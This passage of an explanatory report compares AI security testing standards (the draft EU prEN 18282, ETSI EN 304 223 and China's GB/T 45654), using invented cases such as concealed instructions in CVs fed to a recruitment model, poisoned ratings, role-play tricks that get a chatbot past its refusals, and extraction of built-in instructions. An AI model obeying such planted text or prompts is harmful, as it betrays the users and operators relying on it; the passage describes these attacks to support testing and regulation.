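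The draft uses "data poisoning" more broadly than most of the field does, to include tampering with data that a system looks up while in use. Its fifth class, model flaws, is not really a type of attack because, as the draft notes, a flaw exists whether or not anyone exploits it.

The staffing agency's attack shows how the five kinds of measure differ. To prevent it, the provider could limit how much of the training data comes from any one account. To detect it, the provider could look for accounts whose ratings differ sharply from everyone else's. It could respond by cancelling the next retraining and returning to the previous model, and resolve the problem by deleting the false ratings and training again. The draft defines control as limiting or containing the consequences over time. For example, the provider might show recruiters five randomly chosen applicants alongside the top twenty,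 so that a biased model could not shut anyone out completely.

Unlike a simple list of attacks, the grid makes providers think about what happens after prevention fails. Not every provider has to take all 25 measures, because the scope keeps the Act's phrase "where appropriate".

Prompt injection has no row in the grid. Article 15 doesn't mention it, but the draft partly fills this gap by defining both of its forms and adding a subclause on threats to generative AI models. The subclause runs from page 35 to page 36 and lacks the five subheadings that each class in the grid has. The draft therefore gives prompt injection, the most likely attack on the recruitment program, a less detailed structure than the poisoning of the program's training data.

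### The tests in clause 11

Clause 11, on pages 36 to 39, has nine subclauses. Their headings give the subjects but not how much testing a provider must do or by what method. The explanations below therefore give each term's usual meaning among testers and apply it to the invented program.

A life-cycle trigger is an event that makes a new test necessary. Common examples are a first release, retraining, a new pre-trained component and the discovery of a new type of attack. If each retraining counted as a trigger, a system retrained quarterly would need at least four rounds of tests a year, even where the AI Act requires no new conformity assessment.

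In a poisoning resistance test, the tester adds a known amount of tampered data to the training data, trains the model, and measures how much the outputs change and whether the provider's checks detect the tampering. For example, the tester could act as the staffing agency and falsify 1% of the ratings. The test is practical for the provider's own retraining but not for a language model bought from another company, because the provider cannot repeat that company's training.

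The draft covers adversarial testing in the most detail, with four subclauses on general requirements, identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These assumptions are part of the threat model and can completely change the result. An ordinary job applicant learns only whether they get an interview. Someone with a trial account sees the score for each CV and can revise the text until the score rises. A former employee with a copy of the model can run thousands of attempts at home unnoticed. A buyer can learn very little from a test report that omits which of these three attackers the tester imitated.

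Confidentiality testing measures how much protected information an attacker can obtain. To check whether the program reveals whose CVs were in its training data, a tester could use the model's behaviour to try to distinguish 500 CVs that were in the data from 500 that were not. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so a tester who reaches 52% has learned almost nothing, but 90% would show a serious leak. The draft also classifies the disclosure of built-in instructions as a confidentiality attack, so the tester might try to make the program reveal its scoring instructions.

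The heading "model or algorithm exploitation testing" seems to cover attacks on weaknesses in the design. If the program favours long CVs, for example, a tester could add irrelevant text to 200 CVs and compare their scores before and after.

Composite tests combine several attacks. A tester might first use a trial account to work out the scoring rules, then write a CV to exploit them. The program could pass separate confidentiality and evasion tests and still fail when the attacks are combined, because in each separate test the tester would assume that the other attack had failed. In red-team testing, a group of people act as the attacker and have considerable freedom to choose their methods.

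The last subclause, which is entirely on page 39, concerns acceptance criteria. It is unclear from the heading whether the subclause sets figures, leaves them to the provider or requires something in between.

Members of the drafting group have said more in public about the draft's origins than about its tests. Rob van der Veer is an elected co-editor of the standard, according to a profile by his employer, Software Improvement Group (*Rob van der Veer*). He also founded the AI Exchange at OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. In *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025), he told the foundation's board that he and his colleagues had contributed the Exchange's security framework to the European draft. OWASP's *AI Exchange* is a free, 383-page guide that lists the draft among the standards it shaped. Providers can use the guide as background when preparing, but they can't learn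 from it what clause 11 requires, because the working group had another fifteen months to change the draft after van der Veer's message.

### A test and a pass mark for the invented program

Suppose the provider now tests its measure against hidden text. It assumes that attackers know a language model reads the CVs but never see a score. Testers add concealed instructions to 600 CVs that would normally miss the top twenty. An attack succeeds if the CV reaches the top twenty. Before the test, the provider sets an acceptance criterion that the success rate must be below 2%, with 95% confidence.

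Five of the 600 attacks succeed, because their text is pale grey instead of white and survives the conversion into an image. The observed rate is 0.8% and the upper confidence limit is about 1.7%, so the program passes. If the provider had chosen 1% as its limit, the program would have failed.

The provider then repeats the test with testers who have trial accounts. They can see from the scores exactly how pale the text can be before the conversion removes it, and 40 of their 600 attacks (6.7%) succeed, so the program fails under either limit. The provider could improve the conversion or stop showing scores to trial users. It could also decide that attackers with trial accounts are outside its threat model and report only the first result.

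The same program passes at 2% and fails at 1%, and the two rounds differ only in what the attacker knows. A buyer therefore needs to know the criterion and the threat model as well as the result. Even the stricter round would use attacks the testers thought of in advance, and later attackers may find better ones.

### Does the draft provide objective criteria?

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". In practice, a criterion is objective if two assessors who examine the same evidence reach the same verdict. The Commission's checklist for finished standards similarly calls for wording that prevents arbitrary choices.

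Two of the four principles in the introduction seem to weaken the promise of objective criteria. Principle 4 states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the document does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Criteria can be objective without such a guarantee, just as a car can pass an exact and repeatable crash test without any guarantee that its passengers will survive every crash.

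Principle 3 is harder to reconcile. It notes that techniques are not equally mature or available for all systems. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative measure and justify it in the technical documentation. An assessor must then decide whether the original technique was reasonably attainable and whether the alternative is good enough. Two competent assessors could easily disagree on both points, especially if attainability depends on what the provider can afford.

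Principle 3 could also change the effect of the presumption of conformity. If the standard permits alternatives, a provider might use one and still claim to have followed the standard, and a public authority would then have to prove the alternative inadequate. The legal effect is uncertain. By convention, the introduction to a European standard contains no requirements, and Principle 3 uses "can" instead of "may", the usual word for a permission. But the introduction also states that readers need to apply the whole document in accordance with its principles. A clear rule in clause 10 or 11 would settle whether a provider who uses an alternative has followed the standard.

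There are good reasons to allow alternatives. Researchers have studied defences against altered images for years, but nobody has a dependable defence against prompt injection. A standard that prescribed one technique for all systems would require the impossible of some providers and hold others to a method that attackers had already defeated. Many providers also build on models from other companies and cannot inspect the original training data. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* supports matching cybersecurity duties to the severity and uncertainty of the risk, which requires some room for choice. Van der Veer wanted to present OWASP's role to the press as proof that practitioners make standards practical and fair.

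The main objection is that the provider would judge its own claim that a technique is unattainable. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, no outside body examines the documentation before sale, and buyers don't normally see it. A provider that finds a technique expensive has a motive to call it unattainable, and a competitor that pays for the better protection can't easily show customers the difference. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German institute DIN, describes the standard as not specific to any sector, so an assessor cannot expect it to cover the particular expectations of an industry such as recruitment.

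The objection is strong against letting providers choose the pass mark, but much weaker against letting them choose their security measures. A standard could let providers use any filter and still require them all to test against the same kinds of attacker and report the same type of success rate. It would then have objective criteria for results without prescribing techniques. Whether prEN 18282 does this depends mainly on the acceptance criteria in clause 11. If these let the provider set the pass mark, as in the invented example, they are objective only in a limited sense, because an assessor can verify that the provider met its own target but not that the target was high enough.

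### The enquiry and the publication date

Work on the draft began in October 2024, according to DIN's project page. By February 2025, the working group had approved a first text, and van der Veer reported that it had gone to the Commission and EU countries for consultation. The Commission's review of the AI drafts that month found problems, and the formal enquiry did not begin until 7 May 2026. One reason for the slow pace, according to Seyerlein-Klug's StandICT.eu profile, is that the experts come from such different backgrounds that the work is very difficult. In 2024, JRC, the Commission's research centre, observed that the committee often struggled to agree on what new AI standards should cover.

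During the enquiry, national bodies collected comments and prepared to vote. Danish Standards invited notified bodies and others to a seminar on 28 May and listed a representative of the working group as a speaker. German experts had until 15 July to comment. The draft's catalogue entry still shows it at the enquiry stage and gives no voting result, so it is not publicly known whether it passed. The entry lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

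A positive enquiry vote would allow CEN and CENELEC to skip the formal vote. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the exceptional measures of October 2025 could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. With prEN 18282, providers could end up using vague acceptance criteria until the next edition, even if a national body had objected to them in the enquiry.

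A negative vote would not necessarily cause a long delay. The quality management standard EN 18286 failed its first enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026. The *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that the draft had the support of too few national members and too small a share of the population-weighted vote, and drew 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the committee set aside five days in London in March for the remaining disputes. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the standard was approved in June. According to Digital Policy Alert, its citation in the Official Journal took effect in October.

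At the same pace, and if the Commission accepts the text, prEN 18282 would gain legal effect in about April 2027, some eight months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The Commission could decline to cite the standard if its criteria leave too much to the provider, and providers would then have to show compliance with the cybersecurity paragraph without a presumption of conformity. Providers that want a finished text now can use ETSI EN 304 223, a security baseline for all deployed AI systems, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

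## The ETSI security baseline for all deployed AI systems

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets minimum security requirements for any AI system that an organisation intends to deploy. The 16-page text is free, unlike that of the draft prEN 18282. Its 13 principles and 72 provisions cover a system's life from design to disposal. Most concern matters such as staff training, access control and record-keeping. One principle covers testing, and a few provisions under other principles add to it.

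### From a British code to a European standard

Most of the baseline's wording comes from the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025. The government planned from the start to take the Code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. It consulted on this plan in mid-2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed it.

ETSI published its version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. To make the specification a European Standard, ETSI had to consult the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries, according to its *A world first* (2026). The standard was adopted on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

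The testing principle still matches the British Code word for word, but ETSI changed the status of outside documents. TS 104 223 listed 21 of them as "necessary" for applying it, including frameworks from Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and it was hard to see how anyone could follow them all. In EN 304 223 they are background reading, and an organisation can conform without following them.

### Which systems it covers, and who has duties

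The baseline has no risk threshold. Suppose a chain of dental clinics books appointments through a chatbot that a software company built on a third firm's language model. This use is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so Article 15 does not apply, but the baseline covers the chatbot in full. The only exclusion is for academics who build and test systems purely for research, with no plan to deploy them.

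The baseline applies to a wide range of AI systems but covers only security risks to them. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the consultation that preceded the Code, had the same focus and left wider issues such as safety to other parts of government. No provision sets a level of accuracy, so a chatbot that often books the wrong treatment through ordinary error could still conform.

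ETSI divides the people and organisations around a system into five groups.

| Group | Who belongs to it | In the dental example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Those who create or adapt a model or system | The language model firm and the software company |
| System operators | Those who deploy or maintain a system in their infrastructure | The clinic chain |
| Data custodians | Those who control permissions for the data and its integrity | The office that manages patient records |
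| End-users | Employees and consumers who use the system | Receptionists and patients |
| Affected entities | Others, who do not necessarily interact with the system | A patient who telephones and finds every slot taken |

One organisation can belong to several groups. If the clinic chain adapted the chatbot itself, it would be a developer as well as a system operator. Only developers and system operators have testing duties.

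### Testing before release and before deployment

Principle 9, on testing and evaluation, has six provisions, of which only the first two are compulsory for an organisation that claims to conform.

| Provision | Who | Wording | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | Shall | Ensure that everything they release has gone through testing as part of a security assessment |
| 5.2.5-2 | System operators | Shall | Test before deployment, with support from developers |
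| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Should | Use independent security testers with relevant technical skills |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | Should | Share their findings with system operators |
| 5.2.5-4 | Developers | Should | Check that outputs do not let others reverse engineer non-public parts of the model or its training data |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developers | Should | Check that outputs do not give others unintended influence over the system |

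The operator's test can cover risks that the developer's did not. The software company may have tested the chatbot on an invented appointment diary. The clinic chain connects it to real patient records and lets it cancel appointments, so an attacker could steal and disrupt more. The software company has to support the second test but does not have to share its own results, so the clinics could spend their budget rediscovering weaknesses the company already knew about.

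ETSI also recommends independent testers but does not require them, so a company could have the programmers who wrote the chatbot test it and still conform. Because ETSI does not define "independent", the company could also follow the recommendation by using a team from another department.

The last two provisions are the only ones in Principle 9 that describe specific failures to look for. A tester following them might try to make the chatbot reveal its built-in instructions, or claim to be the clinic manager and tell it to cancel everyone else's appointments. Principle 3 requires organisations to analyse threats, but only recommends that they consider AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning. The introduction mentions indirect prompt injection as a risk, but none of the 72 provisions do.

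The principle on supply chains adds one more compulsory test. Provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and system operators to repeat the evaluations of any model released by someone else before they use it. The software company therefore cannot rely only on the scores that the language model firm published. The provision does not specify which evaluations to repeat, or what to do if the new scores are worse.

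### Updates and monitoring

The testing duties become weaker once the system is in use. Developers "should" treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. They should also help operators evaluate the change, for example by giving them early access. ETSI does not define "major", so a developer could argue that a monthly retraining is minor, although even a small change to a model can alter its behaviour in unintended ways.

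Two compulsory provisions partly fill this gap. Organisations must repeat threat modelling and risk management whenever someone adds or changes a setting. Developers must also ensure that everything they release has been tested, which arguably covers updated models that go out to customers. However, the baseline probably leaves retesting to the developer's judgement, because the separate recommendation to retest after major updates would be unnecessary if every update counted as a release.

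That seems inconsistent with another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, which describes automated and continuing conformity assessment. When ETSI launched it in January 2026, it argued that audits at a single point in time are "no longer sufficient" for systems that change through updates and retraining (ETSI, 2026).

The standard requires system operators to log what the system and its users do. It only recommends that they analyse those logs for anomalies, and that they and the developers track performance over time to detect changes that could affect security. The clinic chain could therefore meet all the monitoring requirements without reading any of the conversations it stores.

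### How a tester might do the work

Principle 9 contains no test methods. Testers can find them in ETSI's technical report TR 103 910, *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025). According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, the institute developed the report with partners including the University of Göttingen, and it provides metrics for correctness, robustness, bias and security. Its scope is therefore broader than the baseline's. A different ETSI committee produced the report, and the baseline doesn't mention it.

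The report lists eleven methods. Some, such as reviews and requirements-based testing, are also used for ordinary software. The chatbot example can illustrate three others.

Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody knows the right answer. The tester takes an input x, changes it in a known way to get t(x), and checks whether the two outputs f(x) and f(t(x)) stand in the relation that they should. For example, the tester asks the chatbot for all free appointments on Tuesday and then for those on Tuesday afternoon. Every slot in the second answer must also appear in the first:

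f(Tuesday afternoon) ⊆ f(Tuesday).

The tester can check this without looking at the diary. If 30 of 2,000 such pairs break the rule, each of those 30 contains at least one wrong answer, though the test does not show which. The method also works for security, because adding a hidden instruction to a referral letter should not change the appointment offered, and any change is evidence of a successful prompt injection. However, answers can be consistent and still wrong, so a chatbot that reported every day as full would always pass the Tuesday test.

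In differential testing, the tester gives the same inputs to two systems that should do the same job and checks where their outputs differ. This suits updates, where the software company could run 5,000 recorded requests through the old and new versions, find that 120 answers differ, and have staff check only those. Staff would miss any mistake both versions make, which is a serious limitation when the versions share training data or the same underlying language model.

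Combinatorial testing reduces the number of test cases. Suppose requests vary in five respects, such as language and type of treatment, with four possible values for each. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values from any two respects. Many faults in ordinary software come from two settings that clash, so these few tests find many faults. With a language model, one success per pair is weaker evidence, because a slightly different wording might have failed.

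### From a provision to a verdict

A buyer who wants proof of conformance needs an assessor with rules for deciding whether an organisation has met each provision. ETSI has assigned these rules to a companion document on conformance assessment, TS 104 216, which WiredGov described in January 2026 as still in development. EN 304 223 lists it among the documents not required for conformance, so an organisation could claim to meet the baseline without using it.

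Assessment rules are much easier to write for some provisions than for others. For the developer's duty to test, an assessor could ask for a list of releases and a dated security report on each, and fail the developer if any report is missing. Rules are much harder to write for Provision 5.1.2-2, which requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". To judge this, an assessor would need a set of attacks and a maximum success rate, and the baseline provides neither. The assessment rules would have to supply both, or assessors could only check that the organisation has documents about resisting attacks.

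### What conformance is evidence of

The baseline's provisions don't justify "full confidence" in the resilience and security of AI systems. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for the baseline, said when ETSI (2026) announced it that the work behind it meant users could have that confidence.

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires testing but no particular result, so conformance is evidence that somebody tested the system, but not that it reached any level of security. Suppose two companies sell booking chatbots to clinics, and each tries 1,000 hidden instructions on its product before release. Three succeed against the first chatbot and 300 against the second, but both companies have met the provision. The second company could defend its result to an assessor because the text sets no threshold for what it means to "withstand" attacks, and states that a higher level of risk will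 remain in AI systems despite controls. The clinics could also decide against an expensive fix, because operators choose controls partly by cost and in line with their own "corporate risk tolerance".

The second company does have one duty that depends on what it found. If developers identify a threat that they cannot resolve, they have to tell system operators, who have to tell end-users. This duty matters to a buyer because sharing test findings is otherwise voluntary. But it could also discourage thorough testing, because a company that tried only ten attacks might find nothing to disclose.

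A minimum standard that covers systems as different as booking chatbots and fraud detection could hardly set one success rate for all of them, for the reasons Bisconti and Galisai gave. Many organisations that deploy AI have probably never tested its security, so two compulsory rounds of testing would be a real improvement for them. The baseline is much less useful for comparing products, because two conforming developers may have assumed different attackers, used different methods and accepted different results.

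### How a voluntary baseline could become compulsory

The baseline is voluntary. The British Code defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", and no law has since made the European version binding. The Estonian standards body, EVS, lists "None" under directives or regulations in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), its entry for the national edition.

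ETSI presents the standard as supporting the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions. But in *AI Security Standards*, Cadzow (2025) told a workshop that ETSI had not been invited to work on the Commission's request for AI Act standards. He added that TS 104 223 and other ETSI work map to most of the Act's requirements. A provider can use such a mapping to organise its evidence, but the mapping gives no presumption of conformity.

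Contracts could spread the baseline without any new law. An organisation that follows the baseline has to investigate any outside provider it works with, and should ensure that the provider follows the baseline too. If the clinic chain wrote this into its contract, the software company would have to follow the baseline.

Governments could write requirements from this voluntary baseline into law, as Britain and Australia did with an earlier ETSI baseline, EN 303 645. That standard, also voluntary at first, covers internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers. Since April 2024, British law has required makers of these devices to meet a few of its requirements, on passwords, vulnerability reporting and length of support. Australia's rules took effect on 4 March 2026, and IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that they require manufacturers and suppliers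 to meet security standards based on EN 303 645.

The device baseline was easier to turn into law because some of its provisions are concrete. StrictDoc's *ETSI EN 303 645* reproduces its password rule, which requires each device's password to be unique or chosen by the user once the device leaves its factory state. An inspector can check that by comparing two devices from the same shop. The device baseline also requires makers to record a justification for every recommendation they do not follow. EN 304 223 has no such clause. If it did, a developer that used no independent testers would at least have to write down why.

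Some provisions of the AI baseline would be just as easy to enforce, such as the duties to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and to keep logs. A legislator could also require a test report for each release. The duty to withstand attacks is more important, but if a law simply copied it, inspectors would have no threshold for deciding whether a system passes.

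## China's generative AI security standard and its numerical pass marks

China's standard for public generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical pass marks, unlike Article 15 and the ETSI baseline. For example, at least 90% of a model's answers to test questions must be acceptable. Most of the pass marks are for tests of whether a service produces content that Chinese rules forbid.

The first version was a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The full national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters include universities, a research institute of the police ministry, and companies that offer generative AI services, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and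 DeepSeek. The Chinese title uses the word *anquan*, which can mean either security or safety, and this helps explain why a cybersecurity standard mostly tests content.

Suppose a company wants to offer Chinese pupils a chatbot that helps with history homework.

### Why providers have to follow a recommended standard

The letters GB/T mark the standard as recommended. It gets its force from the filing system under China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). According to Mondaq, Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. These providers must also file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

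TC260-003 linked the two duties by instructing providers to run its tests when filing and to submit the report. The 2025 standard also states that it supports filing, registration and testing. According to China Briefing, regulators often judge compliance with binding laws against recommended standards like this one.

ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that two leading scholars disagree about whether filing is in practice a registration or a licence. One of them, Angela Huyue Zhang, cites lawyers who observed that many firms only have to register their assessments with local offices. But filing works much like a licence for a company planning a launch, since the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau described it as an entry procedure in December 2026 and the authorities have targeted unfiled services for enforcement.

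### Which services have to file

The Interim Measures apply to services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. *企业AI备案了吗？*, Mondaq's guide to filing practice, explains that a company's duties depend on who uses its chatbot and where the model comes from.

| Situation | Procedure |
|---|---|
| The company trains its own model, or runs an open-source model that nobody has filed | Filing |
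| The company's product calls a model that has already completed filing | Registration with the local internet regulator, a simpler procedure |
| Only the company's own employees use the tool | Usually neither |

A registration case normally remains one if the developer only writes instructions for the filed model or connects it to a collection of documents. Substantial retraining can turn it into a filing case, but no published rule sets the threshold.

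The boundary is also unclear for services sold to businesses, because the Measures do not define "the public". The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026) describes one reading under which a service that a few named business customers use internally is not public, and another under which a standard product open to any business customer may be public.

The category of services that can influence public opinion appears to be broad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list in-car assistants from Mercedes-Benz and Volvo among the services that completed the procedure in November 2025. The Mercedes assistant handles spoken requests, navigation and cabin controls (driving functions come under separate vehicle standards). These have little obvious connection with public opinion, whereas a homework chatbot that discusses Chinese history would be a much clearer case.

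Foreign providers that serve the Chinese public must follow the rules even if they run their models abroad, because the regulator can have their services blocked if they don't. Most multinationals therefore connect their products to a Chinese model that has completed filing, though Siemens filed its own model in December 2025.

### The question banks and the pass marks

If the company runs its own model, it must first write a test whose main question bank has at least 2,000 questions and covers 31 risks. Eight risks concern what the standard calls violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism or promoting violence, and nine concern discrimination. The others are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and two failures specific to sensitive services such as medical information.

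Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. That accounts for 1,130 questions, and the company can choose how to distribute the remaining 870. The company must also write two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions that the chatbot should refuse and one of questions that it should answer. All three banks must cover every language and type of output that the service supports, and the company must update them at least once a month.

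The sample sizes in the table are minimums. "By software" means with keyword lists or classification models (programs that sort content into categories).

| What the company tests | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
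| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, so a filter that deletes bad answers before pupils see them does not improve the score. A live service with a good filter may therefore show pupils a higher share of acceptable answers than its test score suggests.

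If each of the company's sources contained almost 5% forbidden content, each would pass the source check, but the combined data would be only about 95% acceptable and would fail the manual check. The company would therefore have to filter the data after collecting it, which the standard also requires.

The figures differ in formal status. GB/T 45654 puts the 90% mark and the 5% limit on sources in its main text, and the refusal rates, sample sizes and bank sizes in an appendix marked "for reference". TC260-003 had included the refusal rates in its requirements. The change has limited effect, because an assessor who uses the appendix must still judge a service non-compliant if it misses either refusal rate.

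Under TC260-003, the company could run the tests itself or hire an outside agency. The company's legal representative and the people in charge of the safety assessment and the legal review had to sign any in-house report. For a provision that was not met, the report could state that the company used an equally effective alternative or had a plan to comply later. GB/T 45654 drops these rules on signatures and exceptions. Regulators and outside evaluators can use it as a reference, but it does not require an outside test.

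### Why refusal has both a minimum and a maximum

A chatbot that refused every question would be useless, but it would score 100% on the questions it should refuse and could do very well on the main test, because refusals rarely contain forbidden content. It would still fail the standard, which sets a maximum refusal rate for permitted questions. The standard also sets a minimum refusal rate for forbidden questions, so a chatbot that answered everything would fail too.

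Suppose the chatbot estimates how dangerous each question is and refuses any question above a cutoff c. Let F(c) be its refusal rate on forbidden questions and P(c) its refusal rate on permitted ones. Lowering the cutoff raises both rates. To pass, the company needs a single cutoff for which

F(c) ≥ 0.95 and P(c) ≤ 0.05.

At a low cutoff, the chatbot might refuse 288 of 300 forbidden questions (96%) but also 24 of 300 permitted ones (8%), and fail for refusing too many permitted questions. If the company raises the cutoff, the chatbot might refuse only 12 permitted questions (4%) but also only 282 forbidden ones (94%), and fail for refusing too few forbidden questions. Adjusting the cutoff only exchanges one kind of error for the other, so the company has to make the chatbot better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

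The standard requires the test to include questions that a chatbot should answer on sensitive subjects, including China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refused every question containing the name of a revolutionary hero would therefore fail. A specialised model, such as a mathematics tutor, need not answer history questions, but the company must then move that subject to the bank of questions to refuse.

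Neither refusal test checks whether the answers are true, so a chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle still counts as having answered.

None of the pass marks applies to individual risks, so a chatbot can pass despite failing every question on one of them. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the 50 on ethnic hatred make up 2.5%. In a bank of 500 questions to refuse, the minimum of 20 on that subject makes up 4%. A chatbot that failed all the questions on ethnic hatred but answered all the others correctly would typically score about 97.5% on the main test and 96% on the refusal test, and pass both. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this but would require more questions, because a score based on 20 questions is very uncertain.

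### Accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack

The standard requires providers to use technical measures to make answers more accurate, but it sets no maximum error rate. An assessor checks that the company's technical documents describe such measures. Gross inaccuracy is one of the 31 risks, but only for sensitive services such as medical information or psychological counselling, and the question bank needs only 20 questions on this risk. If a medical chatbot got all 20 wrong in a bank of 2,000, its score would fall by one percentage point.

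The standard's provision on "reliability" covers whether answers are well organised and helpful. The standard sets no requirement for reliability in the engineering sense. Its closest provisions require backups and recovery plans for data, models and other components, and an assessor checks that the backup files and logs exist.

A separate TC260 guide on failures in use asks providers to report some serious incidents immediately, for instance if they occur five times within 24 hours or affect more than 10,000 users, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. These thresholds determine when to report and do not set a tolerable failure rate.

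GB/T 45654 covers attacks more fully than its predecessor, TC260-003, which required providers to monitor inputs for malicious traffic and gave mostly ordinary examples, such as attempts to overload a server. The 2025 standard names injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. It also newly requires providers to inspect the model regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find.

An assessor judges all this from documents and logs. The standard has no threat model and no limit on how often attacks may succeed. For example, a chatbot might answer questions it would normally refuse if a pupil tells it to pretend to be a character in a novel. The company could have passed every numerical test without trying this, because the standard does not require the question banks to include disguised questions.

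The company must repeat its safety assessment after an "important" update to the model. The standard does not define "important", so the company has much the same discretion as a developer under the ETSI baseline.

TC260-003 also contained some broader provisions, none with a numerical test, that the 2025 text omits. It told providers to watch for long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological weapons. Providers also had to assess the security of their chip supply.

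### Filings and new rules in 2026

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing and 435 applications had completed registration, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Registrations had more than doubled in ten months, which suggests that much of the growth comes from products built on existing models. The notice counts only services that completed the process, not those the regulator rejected, so nobody outside the regulator can work out how hard it is to pass.

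In 2026, filing also spread to new kinds of service. In July, seven services that run on the user's phone completed filing, and new rules on AI that imitates human interaction took effect, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Three more phone services and one service that imitates human interaction completed filing in September and October. GB/T 45654 already covered phone services in a section on models that run on a device. Such a model must have its own content-review module and must receive security updates when the device is online, because the provider cannot supervise an offline phone.

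A proposed revision of China's general rules for internet information services would add binding rules on some of the topics the standard covers. Draft Article 59 would require training data to come from lawful sources and training to conform to socialist core values, according to United Daily News' *陸修「互聯網管理辦法」人工智慧將納入管理*. The comment period closed on 2 August. Another draft national standard would classify AI applications by security risk.

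### What enforcement and inspections found

In April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against misuse of AI. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists failure to file or register as the first of seven targets in the opening phase, ahead of weak content filters and data poisoning. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that by July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. Huawei added a filing check to its app store's review process, so an unfiled chatbot could lose access to customers before officials noticed it.

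The total covers several kinds of violation, so it does not show how many products lacked a filing or would have failed the standard's tests. In a case described on Mondaq, a company had built a question-and-answer feature on a filed model and assumed that it needed no procedure of its own. The local regulator disagreed and required the company to correct this.

The best outside evidence on filed services comes from inspections that the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau organised in 2026 and reported on 6 December. More than 60% of inspected firms had problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*. One leading developer left the qualifications and training of data labellers to its suppliers without overseeing them. GB/T 45654 requires providers to train and assess labellers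 and to keep records of both, so a complete assessment should have found this.

The inspectors also found prompt injection weaknesses. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reports that attackers could get round the safety training in some models and obtain personal information, built-in instructions or the keys to other software. The bureau concluded that most operators still concentrate on making their models produce fewer wrong statements and lack verifiable controls over outputs and data. According to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况*, it added that filing does not prove safety.

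These press accounts do not say how many firms there were or how the police chose them, so the 60% may not apply to the whole industry. They also contain no rates of acceptable answers or refusals, so they cannot be used to check the scores that providers submitted. But they show that services can complete filing with serious weaknesses in areas where the standard relies on documents.

The pattern fits the standard's design, since careful answers help a model reach the pass marks and the other requirements are mainly about keeping records. But the pass marks may not be the main cause. Chinese authorities punish forbidden content directly, so providers would probably put most of their effort into preventing it even without pass marks.

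### Tuning to a known question bank

With a stated pass mark, a company knows before it files that 89% is a failure, and an assessor can reject the service without arguing over what is "appropriate". An official who wants a stricter rule can propose 95%, and the change will be easy to understand.

The main drawback is that a company can train its model to pass the test. GB/T 45654 lists a version of this among its measures for safer training, in which the company builds a bank of risky questions, uses it to improve the model and then tests again. The company must also build a question bank for the formal assessment, and no rule requires it to keep the two banks separate.

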